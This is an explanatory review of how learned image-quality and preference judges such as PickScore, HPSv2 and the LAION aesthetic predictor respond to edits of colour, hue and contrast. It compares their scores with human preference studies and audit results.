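# Sensitivity of learned image-quality judges to colour and contrast changes

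## What do learned image-quality judges measure, and how much colour and contrast do people prefer?

A learned image-quality judge is a model that takes an image, sometimes with its text prompt, and returns a score for its quality, its beauty or how likely people are to prefer it. Developers use these scores in place of human ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect. They use judges to filter training images, pick the best of several generated images, provide the reward for training an image generator, and rank competing methods. All of these uses assume that people would like a higher-scoring image more.

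That assumption is harder to rely on for colour and contrast. Anyone can adjust them with a slider without changing the picture's content, and people have preferences about them. So if a judge's score rises as a photograph gets more saturated, the judge may have learned human taste or a shortcut that people don't share. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how judges produce their scores and, more importantly, data on what people like.

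### Kinds of judge

An aesthetic predictor rates the image alone. The best-known one comes from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open image-text datasets. It is a very small network that takes an image's vector from a much larger model, CLIP, and turns it into a rating from about 1 to 10. OpenAI trained CLIP's two encoders, one for images and one for text, to place a picture and its caption close together in a shared vector space. LAION trained the predictor on human ratings, many of them from AVA, a collection of photographs from the contest site DPChallenge. *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (Parraga, Penacchio and colleagues, 2025) reports that AVA has 250,000 images, each rated by about 200 people.

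A preference model also takes the prompt, and it learns from people's choices between two images made for the same prompt. PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and HPSv3 are widely used examples. According to *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, ImageReward uses the encoder of BLIP, another image-text model, and the HPSv3 model is built on Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba. Their datasets of human choices have grown from 137,000 for ImageReward to 584,000 for PickScore, 798,000 for HPSv2 and 1.17 million for HPSv3.

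The LAION predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 all start from CLIP features, so whatever CLIP encodes about colour is available to all three. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated models. HPSv3 has a different backbone, but it isn't fully independent either, because Ma and colleagues built its dataset by extending the one used for HPSv2. They also added 57,759 real photographs, chosen by running an aesthetic predictor over a larger collection and keeping the top 10% in each category. If that predictor scores vivid photographs higher, some of that bias went into the new dataset.

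No-reference quality models come from a different line of research, on compression damage and camera faults, and take only the image as input. Many learn to predict the mean opinion score, the average rating a panel gives a distorted photograph. Others, such as NIQE, use no ratings and measure how far the image's statistics are from those of clean photographs, so a lower score is better. CLIP-IQA also uses CLIP, scoring an image by whether its CLIP vector is closer to the vector for words describing a good photo or a bad one.

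A full-reference metric compares an image or video with its original. PSNR applies a fixed formula to pixel differences, while VMAF, which Netflix developed for video, combines several measurements with weights fitted to viewers' ratings. Full-reference metrics treat the original as the ideal. Kuijsters, IJsselsteijn and colleagues (2009) point out in *Influence of Chroma variations on Naturalness and Image Quality of Stereoscopic Images* that this fails whenever people prefer another version to the original, as they often do for colour.

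Finally, some evaluators give the image to a general vision-language model and ask it in plain language for a rating or a choice. The result then depends on the wording of the request as well as the image.

| Kind of judge | Input | Learned from | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | Image | Human ratings of single images | Rating, about 1 to 10 |
| Preference model | Image and prompt | Choices between images for one prompt | Score in which differences matter |
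| No-reference quality model | Image | Panel ratings, or statistics of clean photographs | Varies; for some, lower is better |
| Full-reference metric | Image and original | Nothing (PSNR) or viewers' ratings (VMAF) | Decibels (PSNR), 0 to 100 (VMAF) |
| Vision-language model as judge | One or more images and an instruction | General training on text and images | Rating or verdict in words |

### What the pairwise loss teaches

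Preference models share a training recipe. The network assigns a score $r$ to each image $x$ given its prompt $c$, and a sigmoid turns the gap between two scores into a predicted probability that people choose one over the other:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. If people preferred image $x_h$ to image $x_l$, the loss for that pair is

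$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(x_h \succ x_l \mid c)$$

and training lowers it by pushing $r_h$ up and $r_l$ down. The push is proportional to $1 - P$, so pairs that the model already gets right barely move it. HPSv2's training minimises a KL divergence between the human label and the prediction, which comes to the same thing when the label names a single winner.

Ma and colleagues changed one piece for HPSv3. Annotators disagree, and a single score per image leaves no room for that, so their network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ and averages the sigmoid over both distributions:

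$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \iint \mathrm{sigmoid}(r_1 - r_2)\, \mathcal{N}(r_1 \mid \mu_1, \sigma_1)\, \mathcal{N}(r_2 \mid \mu_2, \sigma_2)\, dr_1\, dr_2$$

This helps with noisy labels. It does nothing about labels that lean consistently one way.

The training data never directly compares images from different prompts, such as a cat and a cathedral, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The loss also contains no information about why people chose one image over another. If the winning images tend to have both better hands and stronger colours, the network can lower its loss by using either cue, and colour is much easier to compute.

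### Measuring colour and contrast

Screens mostly use the sRGB encoding, which stores a pixel as red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. These numbers are convenient for hardware and poor for describing what people perceive. CIELAB is a colour space built for the second purpose. To get there, software undoes the screen's brightness curve, takes weighted sums of the three channels to obtain the standard quantities $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, and divides each by its value for white ($X_n$, $Y_n$, $Z_n$). Then

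$$L^* = 116\, f(Y/Y_n) - 16$$

$$a^* = 500\,[f(X/X_n) - f(Y/Y_n)], \qquad b^* = 200\,[f(Y/Y_n) - f(Z/Z_n)]$$

where $f$ is the cube root, except for very dark values. $L^*$ is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The coordinate $a^*$ runs from green to red and $b^*$ from blue to yellow, so grey sits at zero on both. Chroma is the distance from grey and hue is the direction:

$$C^* = \sqrt{a^{*2} + b^{*2}}, \qquad h = \operatorname{atan2}(b^*, a^*)$$

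Saturation in the HSV colour space, which most photo software uses, has a simpler formula, $S = (\max - \min)/\max$, where max and min are the largest and smallest of the pixel's red, green and blue values. Because this is relative to the pixel's own brightness, an almost black pixel with values (10, 0, 0) has the maximum saturation of 1, although its chroma is about 3, too low to notice. Papers don't use these words consistently, and several experiments on "saturation" changed chroma instead.

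Contrast is the spread of lightness values, and the usual measure is their standard deviation. Cherepkova, Amirshahi and Pedersen (2024), in *Individual Contrast Preferences in Natural Images*, use the same idea on pixel intensities $I$ scaled to run from 0 to 1, under the name RMS contrast:

$$C_{\mathrm{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i,j}(I_{ij} - \bar{I})^2}$$

For the colourfulness of a whole image, many studies use a measure that Hasler and Süsstrunk published in 2003. It needs only two difference channels, $rg = R - G$ and $yb = \tfrac{1}{2}(R + G) - B$, and combines their standard deviations $\sigma$ with their means $\mu$:

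$$M = \sqrt{\sigma_{rg}^2 + \sigma_{yb}^2} + 0.3\sqrt{\mu_{rg}^2 + \mu_{yb}^2}$$

An image scores high if its colours vary a lot, and somewhat higher if they are far from grey on average. Fedorovskaya, de Ridder and colleagues (1995), in *Multidimensional Structure of Colorfulness*, had found that people's judgements also depended on average chroma and its variability. Their formula worked within one scene, but they found no regular rule for comparing different scenes. This is a reason to trust such measures more for comparing edits of the same picture than for comparing different pictures.

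Contrast and colourfulness are also hard to change separately. An ordinary contrast stretch moves all three channels away from a common mid-grey $m$, so that $R' = m + k(R - m)$ and likewise for green and blue. The mid-grey cancels in the differences between channels, so $rg' = k\,rg$, $yb' = k\,yb$ and $M' = kM$. A 20% contrast stretch therefore makes the image 20% more colourful on this measure, until values hit the ends of the scale. Cherepkova and colleagues used a curved adjustment instead, and also measured higher colourfulness at higher contrast. A judge's score may therefore change after a "contrast" edit because the colour changed. Changing $L^*$ alone in CIELAB avoids the problem, at least for colours the screen can show.

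### A pixel at 1.3 times its chroma

A brick-red pixel with sRGB values (200, 80, 60) has CIELAB values $L^* = 49.9$, $a^* = 46.6$ and $b^* = 36.0$, which give a chroma of 58.9. Scaling chroma by 1.3 means multiplying $a^*$ and $b^*$ by 1.3 and leaving $L^*$ unchanged. The chroma becomes 76.6, and the sRGB values become (219, 59, 42). The screen can show this colour because all three values lie between 0 and 255. HSV saturation rises from 0.70 to 0.81, an increase of about 15% for a 30% increase in chroma.

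Scaling the new pixel's chroma by 1.3 again should give 99.6, but the conversion returns a green value slightly below zero, and no screen can emit a negative amount of green light. The original brick red could be scaled by about 1.64 before this happened, compared with only about 1.26 for the more vivid pixel. Whether an edit stays within the range a screen can show therefore depends on how colourful the image already was.

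An out-of-range pixel can be fixed by clipping it or by reducing its chroma, but with either fix, a strong chroma edit changes more than chroma. Clipping is the usual choice, and here it means setting green to zero. The clipped pixel has a lightness of 50.5 instead of 49.9, a chroma of 98.3 instead of 99.6, and a slightly different hue. These differences are trivial for one pixel, but when many pixels clip across a red jacket, shading in the green channel flattens out, and a judge can respond to the lost texture as well as to the colour. Reducing chroma until the pixel fits preserves the hue but makes the chroma change smaller than intended.

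### How much colour people like

Vision researchers ran the basic experiment in the 1990s by scaling the chroma of photographs of natural scenes and asking people to rate the results for quality and, separately, for naturalness. In *Naturalness and image quality*, de Ridder, Blommaert and Fedorovskaya (1995) changed either chroma or hue in CIELUV, a colour space similar to CIELAB, and had ten people rate the images. Both ratings fell as soon as hues moved away from the original, but people were more forgiving of changes in chroma. The two ratings mostly rose and fell together, but they differed slightly and systematically for chroma, because people gave their best quality ratings to versions that they also found somewhat unnatural.

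de Ridder (1996), in *Naturalness and Image Quality*, repeated the chroma experiment at several levels of lightness. Perceived colourfulness kept rising with saturation. Quality and naturalness did not. Both followed an inverted U, rising to a peak and then falling, at every lightness level. The taste for unnatural colour was strongest at the original lightness and shrank as the images got darker.

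*Chroma Variations and Perceived Quality of Color Images of Natural Scenes* (Fedorovskaya, de Ridder and Blommaert, 1997) compared adding a fixed amount of chroma to every pixel with multiplying every pixel's chroma by a constant. It used four scenes, three experiments and ten-point scales. People again preferred images slightly more colourful than the originals, and quality stayed closely related to naturalness.

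Kuijsters and colleagues asked twenty people, all staff or students at Philips Research, to rate two scenes at chroma factors of 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8 on a scale from bad to excellent. Quality was highest at 1.2 and naturalness at 1.0, and both fell off in either direction. With only six levels tested, the true optimum for quality could be somewhat above or below 1.2. The gap between quality and naturalness is also uncertain. It was statistically significant for images shown in stereoscopic depth (p = 0.001), but with a tiny effect size, and it was far from significant for ordinary flat images (p = 0.89). The procedure clipped out-of-range pixels, so some of the drop at 1.8 may come from lost detail rather than dislike of strong colour.

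Not every experiment reaches the falling side of that curve. 

*The effects of color and saturation on the enjoyment of real-life images* (Lin, Mottaghi and Shams, 2023) tested only greyscale, half saturation and the original, so it can't show a peak in preference, but it is informative about lower saturation levels. In each experiment, 33 participants rated 400 photographs, half of them pleasant and half unpleasant, on a scale from −100 to 100. Removing the colour from pleasant images cut the average rating from 33.3 to 23.2 online, and from 29.5 to 22.3 in a laboratory repeat. Halving the saturation had a much smaller effect (30.8 against 29.0). Most of the benefit of colour is therefore already present at half saturation, and the curve flattens towards the original level.

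The effect of colour also depended on what the picture showed. For unpleasant photographs, full colour was rated slightly worse than greyscale (−42.6 against −40.9 online), while the original saturation was rated slightly better than half saturation (−36.5 against −37.0). People were rating pleasantness, which is not quite the same as quality, but the results are still evidence against a fixed bonus for colour that ignores content. When asked afterwards, none of the 33 people in the half-saturation experiment had noticed that saturation varied, so people can respond to a colour change without being aware of it.

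A simple model accounts for much of this. Yendrikhovski, Blommaert and de Ridder (1998), in *Perceptually optimal color reproduction*, proposed that two impressions shape how good the colours in a picture look, naturalness $N$ and colourfulness $F$. Lin and colleagues describe the model as a linear combination, which for a chroma factor $k$ is

$$Q(k) = w\,N(k) + (1 - w)\,F(k)$$

Suppose naturalness has a smooth peak at the original, $k = 1$. The slope there is zero, so a small increase in chroma barely reduces naturalness while colourfulness is still rising. Quality must therefore still be rising at $k = 1$, and it peaks somewhat above it. At higher chroma, naturalness falls faster than colourfulness can compensate, and quality falls. This agrees with the older experiments, which found that the most liked image is a little more colourful than the most natural one.

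The model doesn't specify where the peak lies, which varies by scene. Kalenova, Toivanen and Bochko found one best-rated version in every set of images they tested. It was close to the original for some scenes and far from it for others. A factor of 1.2 is a reasonable first guess for a photograph, but it won't suit every scene.

### How much contrast people like

Contrast seems to behave similarly on average. Kuijsters and colleagues report earlier work in which people preferred black-and-white photographs with more contrast than the original, even though they realised the result looked somewhat unnatural. They explain that raising either contrast or chroma increases the differences between pixels, which makes objects and edges easier to tell apart, whereas shifting hue does not. Cherepkova and colleagues describe a paired-comparison experiment by Calabria and Fairchild, using five pictures,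 in which preference again rose and then fell as perceived contrast increased.

People differ in how much contrast they prefer, though, and an average doesn't show this. Cherepkova and colleagues showed 499 mountain photographs to 22 observers (after dropping three unreliable ones). On each trial, an observer chose among three versions of a photograph with different contrast. The software then moved the next three versions towards that choice, in smaller and smaller steps, until they were nearly indistinguishable. The observers fell into three groups, which preferred reduced contrast, contrast near the original or slightly above it, and clearly higher contrast. The groups differed significantly, and the researchers found no significant link between an image's own properties and the contrast that a group preferred. The sample is too small to rely much on the exact groups. But a judge trained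 on pooled choices can match the average preference of such people and still be wrong for many of them.

### When a dependence on colour is spurious

People rate images higher as the chroma factor rises from 0.4 to 1.2, so a judge's scores should rise over that range too. A judge's dependence on colour is spurious where changing the colour changes its score in a way that doesn't match people's judgements of the same change.

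For a preference model, the pairwise formula makes this fairly exact. Let $x_k$ be an image after an edit of size $k$ and $x_0$ the unedited image, and let $p(k)$ be the share of people who choose $x_k$ over $x_0$. A judge whose scores matched those people would satisfy

$$r(x_k) - r(x_0) = \ln\frac{p(k)}{1 - p(k)}$$

and any difference between the two sides is the spurious part. To take invented numbers, if 55% of people prefer the image at 1.2 times its chroma, the score should rise by 0.20. If only 20% prefer it at 1.8 times, the score should fall by 1.39. A judge that adds 0.2 in the first case and 0.6 in the second is right about the mild edit and wrong by about 2 on the strong one. Scores from an aesthetic predictor don't translate into choice probabilities like this, so there the useful comparison is of shape: whether the score turns down at all, and whether it does so near the point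 where people's ratings do.

People's measured colour preferences depend on how they are asked. Laeng, Øvervoll and Ala-Pettersen (2025), in *Original art paintings are chosen over their “color-rotated” versions*, used 22 abstract paintings and versions of them with all the hues shifted. When people rated each version alone on a seven-point scale, the averages were between 4.3 and 4.6, with no significant difference. When 20 of the same people had to choose among all four versions shown together, they picked the original nearly twice as often as any other. The shifted versions had lost colour contrast, and the researchers suspected that this decided the choices.

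So the researchers ran a second test, online, with 48 people. Each pair showed an original painting beside a copy whose range of saturation had been compressed or expanded by 15%, 30% or 45%. People tended to choose the version with more colour contrast, whether or not it was the original, and the tendency grew with the size of the change. It appeared even at 15%, although other trials showed that people noticed a difference in only about a third of the pairs at that level. The experiment stopped at 45%, and the researchers expect a turning point beyond that.

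If the same gap between choosing and rating holds for ordinary images, a judge could match people's side-by-side choices and still overstate how much they enjoy a vivid image on its own. Side-by-side choices are the right measure for someone picking one image out of four for a client, but ratings of single images are more relevant to someone filling a website with pictures that visitors see one at a time.

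Generated images have no original scene, so a factor of 1.0 means whatever colours the generator produced rather than the colours a camera recorded. Those colours may already be oversaturated, as often happens at a high guidance scale, so the preferred factor could be below 1. Based on the photographic experiments, preference should still peak at some factor, but we can't tell from them where the peak lies for a particular generator.

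### How choices can teach a model to favour vividness

A model trained with a pairwise loss can learn an oversimplified version of people's preferences. Suppose the score is $r = q + \beta v$, where $v$ is vividness and $q$ covers everything else. If two images are equally good apart from vividness and people pick the more vivid one 60% of the time, the loss is lowest when the vividness term contributes $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ to the score gap, which is correct for that pair. If the difference in vividness is five times as large, the term contributes about 2.0, and the model predicts that 88% of people will prefer the more vivid image, even though most of them may find it garish. Real networks aren't linear and can learn that preference falls at high vividness, but only if the training data contains enough images that lost because they were too vivid.

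Parraga and colleagues argue that a narrow range of data can hide a relationship or exaggerate it, and that an inverted U can look like a straight slope when only part of it is visible. Most average ratings in the AVA dataset lie between 4.5 and 6.5, which they think may come from disagreement among raters, since moderate ratings offset the extreme ones. The dataset also leans towards attractive pictures, because people rarely enter ugly ones in photography contests. Their argument is about aesthetic ratings, but it also applies to pairs of generated images if nearly all of them lie on the rising side of the curve.

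Closely matched pairs probably add to the effect. Ma and colleagues give an average annotator agreement of 59.9% for HPSv2's dataset, which suggests that many of its pairs were closely matched. In such pairs, a slight but consistent preference for the brighter or richer image can decide the label. For HPSv3, they recruited 9 to 19 annotators per pair and trained only on pairs with very high agreement, apart from the Midjourney images, whose labels came from users. This filter removes many close pairs, but it would not remove a preference for vividness that nearly everyone shares when the two images are side by side.

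A model can also learn to reward vividness because it appears alongside something else people prefer. If a newer generator draws better faces and also produces richer colour, a model trained on its wins learns to reward both, even if people only cared about the faces. Strong colour also draws the eye, which may contribute. Laeng and colleagues found in their eye-tracking data that the higher-contrast image captured attention. *Contextual decoupling in color preference*, a study of how people rate shared workshop spaces, found that intensely coloured rooms could attract plenty of attention while scoring below several moderate ones.

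This evidence makes a bias towards vividness plausible but doesn't establish it for any particular judge. The experiments on choice used paintings, so applying their results to pairs of generated images is an analogy. Diffusion models do produce oversaturated images, and if enough of these appeared in the training pairs and lost, a judge could instead have learned to penalise excessive saturation.

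## How does a score change when only the colours or contrast of one image are altered?

We can find out whether a judge has a colour bias by changing only the colour of an image and scoring it again. Comparing different images is much less informative, because a vivid photograph of a beach and a dull photograph of a car park differ in far more than saturation.

### The within-image test

The test starts with a set of images and one property to edit. A program makes several copies of each image and moves the property by graded amounts, or doses. For chroma, the doses might be 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8 times the original. The judge scores every copy, and subtracting the original's score gives the effect of each dose:

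$$\Delta_i(d) = s(x_i^{(d)}) - s(x_i)$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score, $x_i$ is an original image and $x_i^{(d)}$ is its copy at dose $d$. All copies of an image have the same subject and composition, so their contribution to the score largely cancels. Averaging $\Delta_i(d)$ over the images at each dose gives the dose-response curve.

The curve also needs error bars, which come from a bootstrap that resamples whole images, because seven copies of one photograph aren't independent observations. Each round draws $n$ images at random from the original $n$, with repeats allowed, keeps all the copies of each image together, and recomputes the curve. After about two thousand rounds, the confidence interval at each dose is the middle 95% of the recomputed values.

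The shape of the curve then matters most. If it is still rising at the largest dose, the judge's score increases with colour over the whole tested range. If it has a peak, it can be compared with people's ratings, which peak at about 1.2 for chroma in photographs.

It is tempting to fit a straight line and report its slope, but this fails for a peaked curve. Suppose the score is $-a(k - k^*)^2$, where $k$ is the chroma factor and $k^*$ is the peak. If the tested doses are evenly spaced around their mean $m$, the least-squares slope is

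$$b = -2a\,(m - k^*)$$

For the same judge, with $a = 1$ and a peak at 1.2, the slope depends on which doses the experimenter chooses. Doses from 0.4 to 1.2 give a slope of +0.8, and doses from 1.0 to 2.0 give −0.6. Doses from 0.8 to 1.6 give a slope of zero, which would make chroma appear to have no effect.

### The audit of August 2026

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) reports the most detailed published test of this kind. The test was originally designed to find out whether judges favour lighter or darker skin. It covered the LAION aesthetic predictor, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2. The last three, which are preference models, were given the neutral prompt "a photo" so that agreement with the prompt would have little effect on their scores.

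The edit shifted CIELAB lightness $L^*$ in the skin region by one of seven amounts, from −15 to +15 in steps of 5, with a soft edge around the region. Xu applied it to 210 real photographs from FairFace, a dataset of faces, to make 1,470 images. A parallel test used 54 faces from the image generator SDXL, covering three scenes, three random seeds and six skin tones, to make another 378.

Xu summarised each curve with two numbers. The fidelity index is the average penalty for moving away from the original in either direction, and the asymmetry is whatever preference for one direction remains. For the largest dose $D$, and up to constant factors, they are

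$$F = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\bar\Delta(D) + \bar\Delta(-D)\right], \qquad A = \bar\Delta(D) - \bar\Delta(-D)$$

When $F$ is positive and $A$ is near zero, the score follows an inverted U that peaks at the original image. A positive $A$ means that lightening the image gives a higher score than darkening it.

| Judge | $F$, synthetic | $F$, real | $A$, synthetic | $A$, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | −0.005 | +0.074* | −0.211* | +0.032* |
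| PickScore | +0.256* | +0.088* | −0.051 | −0.008 |
| HPSv2 | +0.0013* | −0.0008* | −0.0027* | +0.0022* |
| ImageReward | −0.019 | +0.012 | +0.014 | +0.016 |

An asterisk marks values that stayed significant after Xu's correction for the number of tests.

On real faces, the LAION predictor and PickScore gave their highest scores at or near the unedited photograph. On synthetic faces, darkening the skin raised the LAION predictor's score and lightening lowered it. This asymmetry was about 6.5 times smaller on real photographs and had the opposite sign, so a test on synthetic faces alone would have suggested that the predictor strongly favours darker skin.

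Xu attributes the synthetic result to the way SDXL renders different skin tones. That explains differences between generated images well, but it's less convincing here because each face is compared with an edited copy of itself. Another possibility is that the score peaks at a certain lightness, whether or not the image has been edited, and SDXL's faces start out lighter than that, so darkening moves them towards the peak.

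There is some evidence against a fixed peak, at least for real faces. If one existed, the asymmetry should differ between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups, but Xu found no reliable difference for the LAION predictor. With only 30 faces per group, the test could easily have missed a difference. The synthetic result is also less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because the 54 faces come from only nine combinations of scene and seed and so aren't fully independent.

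### Placebo edits and the hue result

An inverted U could mean that a judge penalises changes in skin lightness, or that it penalises editing of any kind. To separate these, Xu made three placebo edits to the same 210 photographs. One applied the same lightness shifts to everything except the skin. Another rotated all hues by 10, 20 or 30 degrees in either direction while leaving $L^*$ alone. The last softened the whole image, either with a Gaussian blur or by shrinking and re-enlarging it. The fidelity indices were:

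| Judge | Skin lightness | Background lightness | Hue rotation | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | +0.074 | +0.060 | +0.032 | +0.436 |
| PickScore | +0.088 | +0.108 | +0.095 | −0.354 |
| HPSv2 | −0.0008 | −0.0020 | −0.0039 | −0.0132 |
| ImageReward | +0.013 | +0.010 | −0.040 | +0.162 |

For the LAION predictor, the background penalty was 0.81 times the skin penalty (confidence interval 0.54 to 1.19). For PickScore, the ratio was 1.22 (0.91 to 1.62). Both intervals include 1, so these penalties have little to do with skin in particular. Xu calls this a fidelity preference.

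The term "fidelity" fits the LAION predictor best, because only it penalised all four edits, though it penalised blur about six times as much as the skin edit. PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred photographs, which is hard to describe as fidelity and is a serious flaw in a judge that people use to select images.

Xu used hue rotation as a placebo when studying skin tone, but its effect on scores is one of the main results on colour. PickScore and the LAION predictor scored faces lower after a 30-degree hue rotation, while ImageReward and HPSv2 scored them higher. In de Ridder's experiments, people's ratings fell quickly as hues shifted, so people would be unlikely to prefer the rotated faces, and the two increases are probably spurious. Human ratings of these images would settle the question, but nobody has published any.

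The audit didn't vary saturation or global contrast. It may have changed contrast by accident, since lightening a face increases contrast against a dark background and reduces it against a pale one. Nearly all of its evidence comes from faces, where people may be unusually sensitive to wrong colours.

### Is HPSv2 really insensitive?

Xu describes HPSv2 as "practically insensitive" to the lightness edit because its fidelity index on real faces is about 90 times smaller than the LAION predictor's. But that comparison uses raw scores, and the judges' scales are very different. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026, *Position*) compared several judges on the same pairs of images, one ordinary and one deliberately unattractive. For images from the generator Flux Dev, the unattractive version scored 3.165 lower on HPSv3, 0.319 lower on ImageReward and 0.035 lower on HPSv2. A change of 0.004 is more than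 a tenth of this gap on HPSv2, though it would be tiny on HPSv3.

Xu didn't standardise the effects before comparing judges, but the published confidence intervals make it possible to do so approximately. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, and the standard error is the spread of the effect across images divided by $\sqrt{210}$. For HPSv2 and hue rotation, the interval runs from −0.0044 to −0.0034, which implies a spread of about 0.0037 from face to face. The average effect of −0.0039 is therefore about −1.1 standard deviations. The same calculation for the other results on real faces gives:

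| Judge | Skin asymmetry | Skin $F$ | Background $F$ | Hue $F$ | Blur $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| PickScore | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −1.9 |
| HPSv2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.2 |
| ImageReward | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.9 |

On this scale, HPSv2 has the largest response of the four judges to hue rotation and blur, and the strongest preference for one direction of skin-lightness change over the other. Its only small response is its overall penalty for the skin edit, which is still at least as large as ImageReward's.

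These figures measure how consistent an effect is across images, and a consistent effect can still be trivial. Guo and colleagues' data provide a separate check on size. Across their ten image generators, ImageReward's score dropped roughly 9 to 16 times as much as HPSv2's for the unattractive images. In Xu's audit, ImageReward's response was about 10 times HPSv2's for hue rotation and about 12 times as large for blur, though in the opposite direction for blur. Allowing for the different scales, HPSv2 is about as sensitive to these edits as ImageReward. This conversion is rough because Guo and colleagues used the later version HPSv2.1 and different images and prompts.

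The scores can also be converted into predicted choices. Models built on CLIP usually multiply the similarity between image and text by a constant, often about 100, before turning it into a probability. If Xu's numbers are similarities before that step, as their size suggests, the gain of 0.0039 for hue rotation becomes 0.39 in the pairwise formula. HPSv2 would then predict that 60% of people prefer the hue-rotated face. For the blurred face, it would predict 79%.

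HPSv2's small score differences also matter when it selects images. Xu repeatedly used each of four judges to pick the best of four candidates. On real faces, HPSv2 shifted the selected skin tone the most, by 4.3 degrees towards lighter on a standard scale of skin colour, while PickScore shifted it 3.2 degrees towards darker.

A less controlled comparison found the same directions. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) trained models that fill in missing parts of images on the preferences of different judges. Based on sample outputs, it concluded that HPSv2 favours bright light, vivid colour and rich detail, while PickScore favours dim light, muted colour and simple compositions. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) repeats the finding. This is some evidence that HPSv2 responds to colour, but it doesn't show how much colour alone contributed, because brightness, colour and detail all changed together.

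### What makes an edit a fair test

An edit can damage an image as well as change the intended property, and the damage may be what lowers the score. Xu therefore measured a side effect for each edit and put it into a regression:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{image}} + \beta \cdot \text{property} + \gamma \cdot \text{side effect}$$

For skin lightness, the side effect was clipping, measured as the fraction of skin pixels pushed outside the displayable range. No clipping occurred within ±15, so no correction for it was needed.

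Xu tested the effect of body width by stretching or squeezing the torsos in 54 generated pictures by up to 20%. Scores from three of the judges formed an inverted U, which could suggest a preference for the original body shape. But stretching a torso also distorts it. Scores correlated at −0.396 with the amount of distortion and at only 0.004 with measured width. Measured width barely changed with the edit ($R^2 = 0.02$), so the near-zero correlation can't show that width has no effect, and the experiment can't support a claim about body-shape preference.

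From this, Xu derived three conditions for a valid edit. The edit must change the property while leaving composition, pose and background unchanged. It must be reversible and must not introduce damage that rises and falls with the property. Finally, a continuous measurement must track the strength of the edit, as measured skin colour did in 97.6% of the real faces.

Saturation and contrast edits easily meet the conditions on composition and measurement, but clipping is a problem because vivid colours reach the limit of what a screen can show sooner than muted ones. A chroma factor of 1.4 may therefore damage a photograph of red tulips but not a muted landscape. Clipping also occurs mostly at high doses, where it can make the curve fall for reasons unrelated to taste. The regression can separate the effects of clipping and taste only if different images start to clip at different doses, so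 a test should include both muted and vivid pictures.

### Saturation and contrast in the distortion databases

Xu had no human ratings of the edited photographs, so the audit can show how scores changed but not whether people would agree with the changes. Two of the best-known databases for testing image-quality metrics have human ratings of their edited images, and both include saturation and contrast edits at five levels. TID2013 has 3,000 images made by applying 24 distortions to 25 originals, and *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) lists contrast change, saturation change and a uniform shift in brightness among those distortions. KADID-10k has 10,125 images made by applying 25 distortions to 81 originals.

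Older no-reference models did badly on these edits. *Learn to Evaluate Image Perceptual Quality Blindly from Statistics of Self-similarity* (2015) tested several on TID2013 by comparing their ranking of the images with people's ranking. Every model had a rank correlation below 0.5 for changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The researchers suggested that the models relied on structure, such as edges and texture, which a colour shift hardly alters.

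For some models the blindness was built in. A common first step, local contrast normalisation, takes each pixel's intensity $I$, subtracts the local average $\mu$ and divides by the local standard deviation $\sigma$ plus a small constant $C$. If an edit changes every intensity to $\alpha I + \beta$, the normalised value becomes

$$\frac{\alpha I + \beta - (\alpha\mu + \beta)}{\alpha\sigma + C} = \frac{\alpha(I - \mu)}{\alpha\sigma + C} \approx \frac{I - \mu}{\sigma + C}$$

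when $C$ is small. The brightness shift $\beta$ disappears completely and the contrast factor $\alpha$ nearly does. *An Attention-Driven Approach of No-Reference Image Quality Assessment* (2016) left contrast changes and brightness shifts out of its experiments for this reason. A judge like this would pass a test for contrast bias with a nearly flat curve, but it would also fail to notice when an image had become unpleasantly grey.

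In *Comprehensive evaluation of no-reference image quality assessment algorithms on KADID-10k database*, Varga (2020) found that models differed widely in how well their scores matched people's ratings. BRISQUE, which uses normalised brightness, had an overall rank correlation of 0.39 with those ratings, while SCORER, which also filters the two colour channels, reached 0.86. Colour information may have helped SCORER, but the models differ in many other ways.

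All the models performed worse on mild edits. SCORER's correlation was 0.84 at the second-strongest level of distortion but only 0.44 at the weakest. Mild edits are the ones that resemble ordinary colour grading, so a judge with a good overall correlation may still handle them badly.

Metrics that compare an image with its original can also be less accurate on some colour and contrast changes. In *A comprehensive evaluation of full-reference image quality assessment algorithms on KADID-10k* (2019), the metric BLeSS-FSIM had a rank correlation of 0.95 on Gaussian blur but 0.69 on contrast change. On the database's two kinds of saturation edit, it scored 0.48 and 0.86, while a variant, BLeSS-FSIMc, scored 0.60 and 0.90. A single average for saturation would hide most of the difference between the two kinds of edit.

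For KADID-10k, people saw the original beside the edited image and rated the difference from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible), according to *Local SVD-Entropy Maps as a Complementary Structural Representation* (2026). An edit that improved the picture could therefore score no higher than one that nobody noticed. Such ratings can't reflect people's liking for slightly boosted chroma, and a judge trained on them learns to treat every visible colour change as damage.

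In TID2013, people instead saw two distorted images and chose the better one, so an improved image could win. *NIMA* (2017) notes that stretching the contrast led to relatively high quality ratings there. The databases therefore measure different things about the same edit, and a judge that does well on one shouldn't be expected to do well on the other.

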